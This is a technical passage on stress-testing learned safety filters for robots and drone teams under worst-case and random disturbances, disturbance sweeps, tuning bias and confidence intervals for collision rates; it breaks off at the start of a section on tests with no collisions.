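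A test concerns one particular controller π, which leaves only the disturbance to choose:

V_π(x) = min { g(x), min over d of V_π(f(x, π(x), d)) }

V_π is never larger than V. Where V_π is negative and V is not, the controller can fail even though a better one would stay safe.

The most harmful disturbance depends on the controller, and a push that changes direction can do more harm than a steady one. Suppose a drone holds its position by accelerating back at 4/s² times its offset, with light damping of 0.8/s times its velocity. A steady wind that accelerates the drone at 0.25 m/s² leaves it 6 cm off target. If the wind instead reverses every 1.6 seconds, in time with the drone's swing, the offset can build up to 20 cm. Stronger damping would reduce this buildup, so a disturbance that is severe for one controller may be a poor test of another.

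### How testers compute an opponent

For a small system, a computer can solve the equation on a grid of states. It starts with the margin g at every grid point and repeats the update until the values settle. The harmful disturbance at each point is the one that attains the minimum. *MADR* (Teoh, Tonkens and colleagues, 2025) puts the practical limit of grid methods below six state variables, and the eight-drone team has 32.

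For larger systems, a neural network can approximate V. DeepReach, an established method, trains the network to satisfy the continuous-time version of the equation at randomly sampled states. MADR adds simulated games in which one player searches for good moves while the other follows the current network. The opponent then applies the disturbance that lowers the learned value fastest. This is usually a full-strength push in the direction given by the slope of the learned value, so an error in the slope can make the opponent push the wrong way.

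Zongo and colleagues use the same idea to falsify observations. Their attacker moves each coordinate to its limit, in a direction set by the sign of the slope of a learned value. This linear approximation is reliable only for small errors, and an error of 60 m is more than half of the 100 m separation the drones must keep. During training, the attacker took the slope from the frozen network of the earlier, non-robust policy, which kept the attacks consistent but prevented them from adapting to weaknesses that the new policy developed.

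Adversarial reinforcement learning trains the opponent by trial and error. *Taming the Adversary* (2026) describes the opponent as a second agent that disturbs the controller during training, either by pushing the system or by altering the controller's commands. Oh and colleagues give the opponent's network the state and the command, and have it learn faster than the controller so that it can keep up with changes. Such opponents usually do more damage than random disturbances. *Multi-agent Robust and Optimal Policy Learning for Data Harvesting* (2025) tested five trained models under uniform random noise and under a trained adversary, and the adversary's noise was generally more harmful.

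Adaptive stress testing also uses reinforcement learning, but it looks for the most likely failure instead of any failure:

maximise p(d) over all sequences d with F(x₀, d) = 1

According to *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), an early application searched for the most likely trajectories to a mid-air collision under a prototype avoidance system. The method needs no access to the controller's internals. *Map-Agnostic And Interactive Safety-Critical Scenario Generation via Multi-Objective Tree Search* (2026) lists later uses on simulated cars whose controllers ranged from simple feedback rules to deep reinforcement learning.

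The result of the search depends on the probability model. Under independent uniform draws, every allowed sequence is equally likely, so the search can't rank failures by likelihood. With independent Gaussian disturbances, the most likely failure is the one with the smallest sum of squared disturbances. This minimum is similar to the least-effort value that LEAP-CBF is based on, with effort measured as energy.

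### ConDR: the same filters against two opponents

*ConDR* (Givens, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) tested learned safety filters against a simple opponent and a learned one. Two aircraft fly at constant speed with limited turn rates. The evader is the controlled aircraft, and the pursuer acts as the disturbance. The evader flies straight until the learned value drops to zero, when the filter takes over. DeepReach penalises overestimates and underestimates of this value equally, so its network often rates unsafe states as safe. ConDR trains the network to underestimate the value instead, with a small added margin.

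An exact grid solution identified starting states from which a perfect evader would always escape. The researchers drew 400 of these starts per training seed, with five seeds for a version with three state variables and three seeds for a version of the same game with six. The simple opponent always turned towards the evader as sharply as it could. The learned opponent took its moves from one fixed DeepReach model. The table gives the collision rate per run:

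| Filter | 3 variables, pursuit | 3 variables, learned | 6 variables, pursuit | 6 variables, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.8% | 21.5% | 14.0% | 16.0% |
| DeepReach | 4.6% | 4.0% | 3.4% | 9.8% |
| MADR | 9.0% | 17.2% | 4.8% | 11.3% |
| ConDR | 0.0% | 0.4% | 2.1% | 7.8% |
| ConDR with MADR | 7.7% | 15.3% | 4.3% | 11.8% |

ConDR has the lowest collision rate in every column. It intervenes only slightly more often than DeepReach (5.5% versus 5.4% of time steps in the first column), so extra caution does not explain its lower collision rate.

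The results vary considerably with the opponent. In the game with six variables, ConDR's collision rate is 2.1% against pursuit and 7.8% against the learned opponent. In the smaller game, 2,000 runs against pursuit produced no collisions, while the learned opponent caused about eight. The collision-free runs limit the plausible collision rate only against pursuit.

The learned opponent is also weaker than a true worst-case opponent, which would cause a collision from every start where simple pursuit does and so could never have a lower collision rate than pursuit. Against the DeepReach filter in the smaller game, the learned opponent caused collisions in 4.0% of runs and pursuit in 4.6%, so the learned opponent missed some collisions that pursuit caused. Givens and colleagues used the same learned opponent against every filter and did not train one to exploit ConDR's own errors.

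The paper's only test with more than two vehicles had no opponent. Three cooperating cars tried to avoid one another from starting states not verified as safe. The collision rate was 15.5% without a filter, 12.6% with DeepReach and 4.2% with ConDR. These figures measure how well ConDR coordinates three cars without disturbances.

### A separate opponent for each filter

In one of their two experiments, Oh and colleagues computed a new opponent for each controller. Their method, the robust Q-CBF, learns a value for each combination of state, command and disturbance. The safety filter checks commands against this value, so it does not need the equations of motion.

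The first experiment balances an inverted pendulum, which fails if it tilts by more than 60 degrees. The researchers compared the learned filter with a hand-derived barrier and a heuristic one. For each filter, they recorded the command at every point of a grid and numerically computed the worst-case disturbance for those commands. They then started 20 runs near the edge of each filter's safe set. All three filters stayed safe in every run.

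This test is much stronger than random pushes, since the opponent is tailored to the controller and each run begins from one of the most delicate states. Passing it still does not certify the filters, because the heuristic barrier also passed even though its safety condition does not hold when the motor's torque is limited.

The second experiment simulates a four-legged robot with 36 state variables, too many to compute on a grid. A force of up to 50 newtons can act anywhere on its torso, in any direction. The researchers trained one opponent against snapshots of many controllers and used it to test every method. In 50 trials per method, the robot stayed safe 100% of the time with the Q-CBF filter, 38% with a filter that switches to a fallback at the last moment, and 16% with no filter.

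The Q-CBF filter uses this same opponent network to predict the disturbance when it checks a command, so its perfect score comes from trials against an opponent whose moves it could predict. The accompanying theorem covers only opponents whose network settings are close to the trained ones, and an opponent trained against the finished filter might expose a different weakness.

Both systems are single-agent: one pendulum and one robot. Neither experiment involves conflicts between neighbours.

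### What follows when a search finds nothing

Suppose a tester searches for a harmful wind for the eight drones, finds no collision and concludes that no allowed wind can cause one. The conclusion follows if all of these statements are true:

1. The search covered every starting state that the claim covers.
2. The search could have produced every disturbance that the bound allows.
3. Whenever a harmful disturbance exists, the search finds one.
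4. The simulator reproduces the real motion and detects every collision.

A test can cover every starting state on a small grid, but not for a team. Twenty starts near the edge of a safe set are well chosen, but they leave other starting states untested.

Many searches also restrict the disturbance. In the work of Zongo and colleagues, chance determines at each step whether the attacker may act, so it cannot choose to keep attacking for a minute. NeHMO was tested with a partner arm that ignored it but did not steer toward a collision. A wind sequence for eight drones moving in two dimensions contains 32,000 numbers over 2,000 steps, and a trained opponent can produce only a small part of the possible sequences.

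The assumption that the search always succeeds is the weakest. Teoh and colleagues show this by pairing every evader with every pursuer in a chase between two wheeled robots. All 100 starts lay just inside the region from which, according to the grid solution, a perfect evader escapes. ISAACS is a method that trains both players together by adversarial reinforcement learning. The table gives the share of runs in which the pursuer caught the evader:

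| Evader | Grid pursuer | MADR pursuer | DeepReach pursuer | ISAACS pursuer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid solution | 10% | 10% | 0% | 6% |
| MADR | 17% | 17% | 1% | 7% |
| DeepReach | 71% | 58% | 45% | 63% |
| ISAACS | 60% | 55% | 20% | 32% |

The ISAACS evader looks fairly safe against the DeepReach pursuer, which catches it in 20% of runs, but its own training opponent catches it in 32% and the grid pursuer in 60%. The MADR evader almost always escapes the DeepReach pursuer, so a tester who had only that pursuer would not discover that a stronger one catches it 17 times as often. Even the grid evader loses 10% of the games it should win, probably because the grid and the time steps introduce errors.

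When the search finds a collision, the tester replays the recorded starting state and disturbance to confirm it, and checks that the disturbance stays within the bound. This proves that the simulated controller is not safe against all allowed disturbances, regardless of how strong the search was. Extending the conclusion to real drones requires only the further assumption that the simulator is accurate.

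Testers can make a search that finds no failures more informative by first running it on a controller with a known flaw, such as too small a safety margin. If the search misses that flaw, finding no failures in other controllers is weak evidence that they are safe. Testers can also train a new opponent against the finished controller and use it alongside simple ones, such as steady pushes and pursuit, counting a starting state as failed if any opponent causes a collision. Even with these steps, the search cannot prove that a controller is safe. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* likewise notes that stress tests and random simulation do not cover all possible scenarios, and that only formal methods provide guarantees, under stated assumptions.

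### Whether worst cases are realistic

Critics of worst-case tests object that the harmful disturbance may never occur. No natural wind pushes each of eight drones towards its nearest neighbour at full strength and reverses in time with that drone's swing. Designing for such a wind can also restrict the drones' movement. In *From Space to Time* (2025), drones fly through a simulated city with random wind fields. Many drones crashed when their filters ignored how the wind varies from place to place, but a filter built for the worst wind within the bound confined the drones to a small area away from the obstacles.

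*Safety-Aware Imitation Learning via MPC-Guided Disturbance Injection* (2025) disturbs an expert controller while it generates training examples for a learner. Adversarial disturbances reduced the learner's collisions, while random noise did not help. When the bound was too large, however, the adversarial disturbances pushed the robot into states from which even the expert could not recover, making the examples less useful.

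Some failures are also weak evidence about the controller because no driver could have prevented them. *Teach-to-Crash* (2026), which uses language models to generate collisions for simulated cars, counts a collision as avoidable if the car had at least 5 m of space to the side or enough room to brake shortly beforehand. In one set-up, only about 40% of the collisions met this test. The ConDR collision rates tabulated above avoid this problem because those runs started only from states that a perfect controller could survive. Givens and colleagues also ran the two-aircraft games from unverified starting states, where some collisions may have been unavoidable.

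Random sampling has the opposite weakness, since it can miss rare and harmful outcomes. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (Seo and Bajcsy, 2026) compared both errors on a simulated car with a known worst case. The filters used a learned model that predicts the next state from camera images. A filter that planned for the average prediction missed 34% of the unsafe states. One that sampled ten predictions and planned for the worst missed only 2%, but it also rejected 16% of the safe states. A filter that searched for the worst prediction within a calibrated set of plausible ones missed 7% and rejected 2%. It also had the lowest failure rate in driving tests, at 2.1%, compared with 3.4% for the ten-sample filter and 21.8% for the filter that used the average prediction.

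Any disturbance of up to 0.5 m/s² that causes a collision refutes the claim that the controller is safe against all such disturbances, however unlikely or unrealistic that disturbance is. A developer who considers it absurd can narrow the claim, for instance by limiting how fast the wind may change or by requiring the wind to be similar for all drones, and then repeat the search under the new bound.

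To estimate how many collisions to expect in a year, an operator needs a wind model with realistic strengths and gust durations. A worst-case search cannot provide that estimate, but it is the better test when someone chooses the disturbance, as a GPS spoofer or a hostile drone does, or when developers want to find weaknesses before a random test happens to hit them. Adding steady pushes in a few directions, different for each drone, takes almost no extra effort in either test, and steady wind is common enough to make these cases plausible.

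## Varying the disturbance level

Testers run a sweep, repeating the test at several disturbance levels and plotting the safety and success rates against the level. A single level is not enough because two controllers that avoid every collision in a wind of 0.25 m/s² may differ sharply at 0.5 m/s², and because results at one level don't show how much more wind the team could withstand. A sweep works with either random disturbances or a worst-case search.

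### Designing a sweep

Suppose the eight drones trained in winds of up to 0.5 m/s². A sweep could then use these levels:

| Wind limit | Relation to training | What the level measures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m/s² | No wind | Collisions that the wind cannot explain |
| 0.25 m/s² | Below the training bound | Performance in familiar conditions |
| 0.5 m/s² | At the training bound | Performance in the hardest familiar wind |
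| 0.75 m/s² | Above it | Performance in unfamiliar wind, with a quarter of the braking left |
| 0.9 m/s² | Far above it | How the team fails near its physical limit |

The zero level is important because it measures how often the drones collide without wind. If 4% of episodes contain a collision in still air and 5% do in wind, most of the 5% reflects a weakness that the wind did not cause. Testing beyond 1 m/s² is of little use because the drones can no longer brake against such a wind, whatever the network does.

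The tester should reuse the same starting positions and goals at every level. Otherwise, an unlucky draw of crowded starts at 0.5 m/s² could look like an effect of the wind. With random wind, the tester can also draw each sequence of gusts once, with a maximum strength of 1, and multiply it by the level. Each drone then receives the same pushes at the same moments, but they are stronger at higher levels. A worst-case search has to run again at each level, since the most harmful push in a light wind may not be the most harmful in a strong wind.

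Most teams face several disturbances, such as wind, motor lag, sensor error and radio delay. Testing every combination of these four at five levels each, including zero, takes 5⁴ = 625 conditions. Varying one disturbance at a time while the others stay at zero takes only 17, and if the safety rate drops, the tester knows which disturbance caused it. A few combined conditions should follow, because disturbances that are harmless separately may be harmful together.

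*RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares training methods for reinforcement learning in a large sweep, with up to four severity levels for each factor. For a simulated hopping robot, the mildest level changes gravity by 10% in either direction and the most severe by 40%. The sweep tests every method at the same settings, with five training seeds and 20 episodes per condition. For a humanoid robot, the test settings are inside the training range, on its edge and beyond it. For example, training included command delays of 20 to 60 milliseconds, and one test used a delay of 80 milliseconds.

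All of these tasks have a single agent, and most of the scores measure reward instead of safety, but the results still illustrate why testing at one disturbance level is not enough. Methods designed for robustness led standard ones by 10.3 points at the mildest level but by only 5.1 at the most severe, on a scale where 100 is a good reference score. In two tasks with combined disturbances, the combination did more damage than any of the disturbances alone and cut the strongest methods' scores by more than half.

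### The bounds in training, in the filter and in the test

"A disturbance of 0.5" could refer to any of three quantities. The training bound limits the disturbances applied to the network during training. The assumed bound is the value a safety filter uses to calculate its safety margin. The test level is the disturbance the tester applies. A developer might train the drones with a bound of 0.5 m/s², add a filter with an assumed bound of 0.25 m/s² and test the whole system at 0.75 m/s².

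The assumed bound affects flight even in still air. Two drones that approach each other at 1 m/s each need the following gaps to stop in time, according to the filter:

| Wind that the filter assumes | Gap that it demands |
|---|---|
| 0.25 m/s² | 1.33 m |
| 0.5 m/s² | 2.0 m |
| 0.75 m/s² | 4.0 m |

Assuming too low a bound on the wind tends to cause collisions. If the real wind reaches 0.5 m/s², for example, a filter that assumes 0.25 m/s² starts braking 67 cm too late. Too high a bound tends to leave drones short of their goals. A filter that assumes 0.75 m/s² requires a gap as wide as the whole starting square, so the drones would have to cross the square very slowly.

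The meaning of a collision depends on the disturbance level. If the disturbance is within the assumed bound and the agents start from a state that the filter rates as safe, a collision means something in the filter is wrong, such as an error in the network or a time step that is too long. A collision above the assumed bound does not contradict the filter's guarantee, but it helps to measure how quickly safety declines once the guarantee no longer applies.

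A filter that learns its value function against a bounded opponent uses the opponent's bound both in training and in flight, so its training bound and assumed bound are the same. A hand-designed barrier has an assumed bound but no training bound, and a reinforcement-learning policy without a filter has only a training bound.

### LEAP-CBF under three disturbances

So and colleagues compared LEAP-CBF, their least-effort filter, with four other filters. One learned its barrier without disturbances. Another, HJI, learned against an opponent whose disturbance was limited at each instant. The other two were a hand-designed barrier and a robust version of it. HJI and the robust hand-designed barrier assumed a disturbance bound of 0.5 unless stated otherwise.

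For each filter, the researchers varied two parameters. The first, α, controls how quickly the barrier value may fall, and they tried 0.1 and 0.5. The second, D, is a threshold they subtracted from the barrier value, which makes the filter more cautious. They tried 20 evenly spaced values of D, from zero to the highest barrier value they had measured for that filter. This gives 40 combinations per filter. With 200 seeds for each combination, testing one filter at one disturbance level takes 8,000 runs.

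| Task | Agents | Varied besides α and D | Plotted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering past an obstacle | One car | Strength of the steering noise | Fastest arrival among settings with at least 95% safety |
| Crossing a crowd | One filtered robot and five others | Bound that HJI assumes | Safety rate against completion rate |
| Swapping positions | Six | Motor lag | Safety rate against share reaching the goal |

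In the first task, a car drives at constant speed and can only steer. The noise has a correlation time of 0.5 seconds, and the simulator clips the sum of command and noise at the steering limit. As the noise grew, LEAP-CBF reached the goal sooner than the other filters that met the 95% requirement. In the example paths, it steers the car close to the obstacle, but on a heading from which only a large disturbance would cause a collision.

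In the crowd task, a controlled robot with a top speed of 0.6 m/s has to travel 12 m, which takes at least 20 seconds. It moves among five agents that normally travel at 0.9 m/s, so they can catch up with it. Once an agent comes within sensing range, an adversary may briefly push it towards the robot. The safety rate is the share of episodes without a collision, and the completion rate is the share in which the robot crosses the finish line. LEAP-CBF had the better trade-off curve between the two rates.

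In this task, the researchers also varied the bound that HJI assumes. HJI was not robust enough against the pushes when the bound was small, and it held the robot back when the bound was large. LEAP-CBF did better than every version of HJI tested, without assuming any limit at each instant. However, its threshold D, which the researchers also varied, plays a similar role and still has to be chosen. In a simpler test with one moving point, larger assumed bounds again made HJI safer but also made it intervene more, while LEAP-CBF matched the safest versions with less intervention.

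In the third task, six agents start at rest and swap positions. Their motors follow each command with a lag that was absent from training:

a_exec(t+1) = λ·a_exec(t) + (1 − λ)·a_cmd(t), with λ = exp(−Δ/τ)

Here a_cmd is the commanded acceleration, a_exec the acceleration the motors deliver, Δ the time step and τ the lag. For a drone flying at a steady 1 m/s that then brakes at 1 m/s², a lag of 0.1 seconds lengthens the stopping distance from 50 to about 60 cm, and a lag of 0.3 seconds to 76 cm. LEAP-CBF kept the best trade-off curve as the lag grew. HJI was competitive at moderate lag but became much worse at larger lags.

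So and colleagues also ran a hardware test in which a four-legged robot walked between waypoints while a small drone flew nearby. The drone kept a constant speed and direction in training but turned towards the robot at random in the test. LEAP-CBF again did best, ahead of HJI.

The paper presents all these results only as plots, without numerical safety, completion or arrival rates. The plots show which filter did better but not by how much. For the swapping task, the paper also does not specify whether the rates are percentages of agents or of episodes.

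The choice of disturbances may favour LEAP-CBF. The pushes in the crowd are brief, and the error from motor lag fades after each change of command. Both suit a filter designed for disturbances with limited total effort. The steering noise lasts for the whole run but keeps changing direction. The sweep does not include a steady push, for which an instantaneous bound is more natural. The swapping test is the most relevant to learned teams, but it uses only one team size, so it does not show whether the advantage would hold with more agents.

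### Certified and observed robustness

Sweeps measure how a controller performs under the disturbances the tester applies. For small systems, a verification program can instead compute a certified bound, the largest disturbance limit for which it proves that the controller always succeeds. Wang, Wu and Singh (2026), in *Formal Synthesis of Certifiably Robust Neural Lyapunov-Barrier Certificates*, report both kinds of result for two single-agent systems, an inverted pendulum and a spacecraft docking with another.

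Their method trains a network V whose output must fall by at least a fixed amount at each step until the system reaches its goal. This condition must hold for every next state within a distance δ of the predicted one. V starts below the values it assigns to unsafe states, so a system whose V keeps falling never enters them. V also has a lower limit, so it cannot fall forever and the system must reach the goal.

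A disturbance of size δ can raise V by at most L·δ, where L is the maximum steepness of V. One training method therefore caps L, and another requires V to fall by an extra L·δ at each step. Adversarial training instead searches for the disturbance that raises V the most and trains the network on it.

To measure observed robustness, the researchers ran each controller from 10,000 random starts. At every step, an attack changed the state within the limit so as to raise V as much as possible. A run succeeded if the system reached its goal within 200 steps without entering an unsafe state. The table gives the docking results, averaged over two trained models per method:

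| Training | Certified bound | Success, attack of 0.01 | Attack of 0.03 | Attack of 0.05 | Random noise of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.0094 | 100% | 41% | 34% | 100% |
| Capped steepness | 0.0172 | 100% | 100% | 83% | 100% |
| Extra fall | 0.0156 | 100% | 100% | 86% | 100% |
| Adversarial | 0.0131 | 100% | 51% | 17% | 100% |

The attacks are strong compared with the spacecraft's thrusters, which can change its velocity by about 0.083 m/s in a one-second step. An attack of 0.05 can cancel 60% of that change and also shift the position by 5 cm. Random noise of the same size caused no failures, so a sweep using only random noise would have made all four methods look equally safe.

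With capped steepness, the proof covers all disturbances up to 0.0172, and the attack caused failures at 0.05. For at least one of the two models behind the average, the largest disturbance that the controller always survives must therefore lie between these values. The result of 100% at 0.03 does not narrow this range, because the attack may have missed a harmful sequence. The attack searches only one step ahead and relies on the controller's own V, so a controller whose V predicts danger poorly could look more robust than it is.

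A higher certified bound also does not guarantee better results when disturbances exceed the bound. On the pendulum, capped steepness had a slightly higher certified bound than adversarial training (0.0084 versus 0.0078), but under an attack of 0.01 it succeeded in 70% of runs, while adversarial training succeeded in 89%.

Certified bounds also vary between training runs. In the main pendulum experiment, capping the steepness raised the certified bound from 0.0015 to 0.0084, a factor of 5.6. When Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with five trials, the average bound was 0.0042 without the cap and 0.0072 with it, a factor of only 1.7.

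### Matching simulation with field trials

A sweep in simulation is useful for real robots only if the simulated disturbances have the same effect as real ones. In *Sim-to-Real Transfer and Robustness Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Control with Integrated Perception*, Batista, Aravecchia and Pradalier (2026) checked this with a small boat that collects floating waste. They tested 14 conditions with the same 15 goals each, for a total of 210 trials in simulation and 210 on the water.

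The test has one vessel and no obstacles, so it measures precision instead of collision avoidance. A trial succeeds if the boat's centre passes within 15 cm of the target on the first approach. The table shows some of the conditions. Effort is the sum of the motor commands divided by the distance to the goal.

| Condition | Successes in simulation | Successes on the water | Effort on the water |
|---|---|---|---|
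| No added disturbance | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 | 32.9 |
| Right thruster 10% weaker | 15 | 15 | 34.8 |
| Right thruster 30% weaker | 15 | 15 | 40.2 |
| Right thruster 50% weaker | 15 | 14 | 53.1 |
| Position estimate 0.1 s late | 15 | 15 | 32.9 |
| Motor limit missing from training | 14 | 11 | 64.4 |
| Missing motor limit and late position | 10 | 9 | 64.0 |
| Strong combination of thruster loss, payload and camera error | 15 | 15 | 54.9 |

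Training varied thruster strength by up to 10%, so losses of 30% and 50% are well outside the training range. The success rate barely changed, but effort rose by 22% at a 30% loss and by 61% at a 50% loss. The boat was using up its spare capacity before it began to miss targets. Testers of drone teams could look for the same warning in the smallest separation between drones or in how often the motors reach their limits.

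The motor limit caused the most failures. The boat's electronics slow down every change of command, and switching from full reverse to full forward takes up to two seconds. Batista and colleagues trained a second controller without this limit, then ran it with the limit. It swerved from side to side and missed 4 of 15 targets on the water, compared with 1 in simulation. The late position estimate did no harm by itself, but combined with training without the limit it led to 5 misses in simulation and 6 on the water, an effect that changing one factor at a time would not have revealed.

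With 15 trials per condition, one miss changes the rate by almost 7 percentage points, so small differences between simulation and the water tests mean little. The researchers also used only one of their five trained controllers for most conditions. The effort figures are more informative because they stay within 3% of each other for all three thruster losses.

Disturbances with the same name can differ in size between simulation and physical tests. For the moderate payload condition, the simulation moved the boat's centre of gravity 10 cm to one side. On the water, Batista and colleagues mounted a 5.2 kg load 10 cm off centre on a boat of about 36 kg, which moves the overall centre of gravity by only about 1.3 cm. Despite this smaller shift, the boat needed 15% more effort than the simulation predicted. They attribute such gaps to drag and weight shifts that the model leaves out.

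### Reading the curves

The following invented results for two drone controllers illustrate the common ways to summarise a sweep. Each figure is the share of episodes without a collision.

| Wind limit | Controller A | Controller B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m/s² | 100% | 97% |
| 0.25 m/s² | 99% | 97% |
| 0.5 m/s² | 97% | 96% |
| 0.75 m/s² | 84% | 95% |
| 0.9 m/s² | 51% | 78% |

The loss from the undisturbed case is the safety rate without wind minus the rate at a given disturbance level. At 0.5 m/s², A loses 3 points and B loses 1. B is less sensitive to the wind, but A is still safer at that level because its rate without wind was higher. The safety rate is therefore the useful measure for deciding which controller to fly, while the loss is useful for measuring the wind's effect.

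Another summary is the highest tested level at which the safety rate is at least 95%. This is 0.5 m/s² for A and 0.75 m/s² for B. The true limit for A lies between 0.5 and 0.75 m/s², and finding it more precisely would require testing more levels in that range. A level should count only if every lower tested level also reaches 95%, because otherwise one lucky result at a high level could hide a failure below it.

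The two curves cross between 0.5 and 0.75 m/s², so neither controller is safer at every level. A is the better choice for an operator who grounds the team in winds above 0.5 m/s², and B is better for one who cannot avoid stronger winds. Averaging over the five levels gives 86% for A and 93% for B, but this ranking depends on the choice of levels, and A would have the higher average if the levels only went up to 0.5 m/s².

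Curves from actual tests can also cross. In the docking test, adversarial training scored 51% and standard training 41% under an attack of 0.03, but under an attack of 0.05 adversarial training scored only 17% and standard training 34%. Wang and colleagues had used attacks of up to 0.01 in the adversarial training, and they interpret the drop as a failure to generalise to larger attacks.

Small dips and rises often come from sampling. Tayal, Tayal and colleagues (2025), in *V-OCBF*, tested safety filters for a single simulated vehicle with random noise added to the steering. They ran 500 trials with each of five seeds and report these safety rates with standard errors, which estimate how much an average varies by chance:

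| Filter | No noise | 5% noise | 10% noise | 20% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-OCBF | 98.28 ± 0.54 | 98.08 ± 0.61 | 97.84 ± 0.68 | 97.94 ± 0.48 |
| CCBF, an earlier method | 93.56 ± 0.56 | 93.72 ± 0.58 | 93.68 ± 0.80 | 93.76 ± 0.38 |

The standard errors are much larger than CCBF's slight apparent gain in safety with noise, V-OCBF's apparent recovery between 10% and 20% noise, and V-OCBF's overall decline of 0.34 points. There is therefore no reason to look for a cause for any of these changes.

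A flat curve may also mean that the disturbance was too weak to matter. If the noise in this test has a standard deviation of 0.2 radians per second and changes every 0.01 seconds, it typically turns the vehicle by less than 3 degrees in 5 seconds. A steady error of the same size would turn it by 57 degrees. Tayal and colleagues conclude that their filter tolerates moderate errors in its model of the vehicle, but such errors tend to persist, whereas this noise mostly cancels out.

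In a worst-case sweep, a perfect attacker can never do less damage at a higher limit, because every disturbance within a limit of 0.03, for example, is also within a limit of 0.05. Yet in one of Wang and colleagues' additional docking tests, the success rate rose from 10.9% at 0.03 to 12.1% at 0.05. Unless this rise is due to chance, the attack at 0.05 missed harmful disturbances that the attack at 0.03 had found. Under random disturbances, a real rise is possible, for instance if stronger gusts separate drones that are blocking each other.

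### Choosing settings after seeing the results

A developer who has run the whole sweep can make either of the invented controllers look better by reporting a single level. A does better by 1 point at 0.5 m/s², and B does better by 11 points at 0.75 m/s². The result at the reported level may be correct, but readers will assume that the developer chose the level for a reason unrelated to the outcome. Publishing the rates at every level or choosing the main level in advance removes the problem.

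Picking the best filter setting from the test results creates a bias even when the developer reports everything honestly. Suppose a filter has a true safety rate of 93% and the requirement is 95%. In a test with 200 episodes, it passes if at most 10 have a collision, which happens by luck about one time in six. If ten settings all have a true rate of 93% and each has its own 200 episodes, the chance that at least one passes is 84%. The developer would then report a setting that passed, and its safety rate would probably fall below 95% in a new test.

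This concern applies to the steering task of So and colleagues, who plot the fastest arrival among settings with at least 95% safety. They do not describe using separate episodes to choose the setting. Each of the five filters had 40 candidate settings, so the selection probably helped all of them, but not necessarily equally, because a filter with many settings whose true safety rate is just below 95% has more chances to pass by luck.

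The main result of V-OCBF may be another example. Tayal and colleagues tested five values of a training parameter and obtained safety rates from 96.53% to 98.28%. They write that they used 0.9 in the main experiments, which scored 97.72%, but the main table reports 98.28%, the score of the best value, 0.99. The difference of 0.56 points is within the statistical error and does not affect the ranking, since the best competing method reached 95.78%, but it could have decided the comparison with a closer competitor.

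Suppose the drones collide at a disturbance level of 0.75 m/s², and the developer raises the filter's assumed bound from 0.5 to 0.75 m/s² before repeating the same episodes. The new result may reflect a real improvement, but it no longer measures how the drones cope with wind stronger than the filter assumes. To measure that again, the tester needs a level above 0.75 m/s². Because the developer adjusted the filter in response to these episodes, the drones may also do worse from other starting positions than they do in the repeated test.

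The remedy is to keep two sets of starting positions and disturbances. The developer uses one set to choose the network, the safety margin and the assumed bound, then freezes them and tests them once on the other set. In *Unified Planning–Learning Framework for Robust UUV Navigation Under Partial Observability*, Deowan and Kelasidi (2026) followed part of this procedure for a single underwater vehicle. They chose the reward weights by hand from validation runs, kept them fixed for all comparisons and tested every variant on the same seeds and scenarios.

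Fresh episodes take little compute in simulation. If the developer picks one of 40 settings using 8,000 runs, testing the chosen setting on another 200 adds only 2.5% to the number of runs and removes the bias introduced by selection. On hardware, where each flight takes time and may damage a drone, the developer can tune in simulation and save all the real flights for the final test. If neither is possible, the paper should at least report how many settings the developer tried, so that readers can correct for multiple comparisons.

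## How much one measured rate can show

Even fresh episodes with a frozen controller are only a sample of the flights the team could make. The true collision rate is the share of episodes that would contain a collision if the tester ran such episodes forever. Suppose the eight drones fly 50 episodes and two contain a collision. The measured rate is 4%, but a controller with a true rate of 2% or 8% could easily have produced the same count.

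### Intervals for a collision rate

Score each episode as 1 if it contains a collision and 0 otherwise. If every episode has the same collision probability p and no outcome affects another, the number of collisions k in n episodes follows the binomial distribution:

P(k) = C(n,k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n−k)

Here C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k episodes out of n. A 95% confidence interval is a range computed by a method that covers the true p in 95% of repeated tests. The usual plus-or-minus formula, known as the Wald interval, starts from the measured rate p̂ = k/n:

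p̂ ± 1.96 · √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

For two collisions in 50 episodes, the 95% normal-approximation interval is 4% ± 5.4%, or −1.4% to 9.4%, although a rate cannot be negative. With no collisions, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point at 0%, which wrongly implies that 50 episodes are enough to rule out collisions. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026), on testing software agents, notes that the interval also shrinks to a point when the measured rate is 100%.

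The formula fails because it estimates the measured rate's uncertainty from the measured rate itself. If the true collision rate is 1%, about 60% of 50-episode tests have no collision, and each of these produces an interval that contains only zero. The supposed 95% interval then contains the true rate in only 39% of tests.

The Wilson interval uses the uncertainty at each candidate value of p instead. It keeps every p that lies within 1.96·√(p(1 − p)/n) of the measured rate. Solving for p gives

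[p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z · √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

For the drones, the numerator is 0.0784 ± 0.0665 and the denominator is 1.0768, so the interval runs from 1.1% to 13.5%.

The Clopper–Pearson interval works directly with binomial probabilities. Its upper limit is the value of p at which two or fewer collisions would occur in 2.5% of tests, and its lower limit is the value at which two or more would. Statistical software finds both from the beta distribution, whose quantile function is B:

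lower limit = B(0.025; k, n − k + 1)

upper limit = B(0.975; k + 1, n − k)

| Method | 2 collisions in 50 episodes | 0 collisions in 50 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Wald | −1.4% to 9.4% | 0% to 0% |
| Wilson | 1.1% to 13.5% | 0% to 7.1% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0.5% to 13.7% | 0% to 7.1% |

Clopper–Pearson intervals cover the true rate in at least 95% of tests, whatever the rate and the number of episodes. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) uses them for this reason to decide whether a buyer should accept a controller whose inner workings the vendor keeps secret. Wilson intervals are usually narrower, but their coverage can fall below 95%. With a true rate of 0.35% and 50 episodes, their coverage is 84%, because a single collision puts the lower limit just above the true rate. An interval that misses in this way makes the controller look worse than it is, which matters little for a safety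 claim.

### When no episode has a collision

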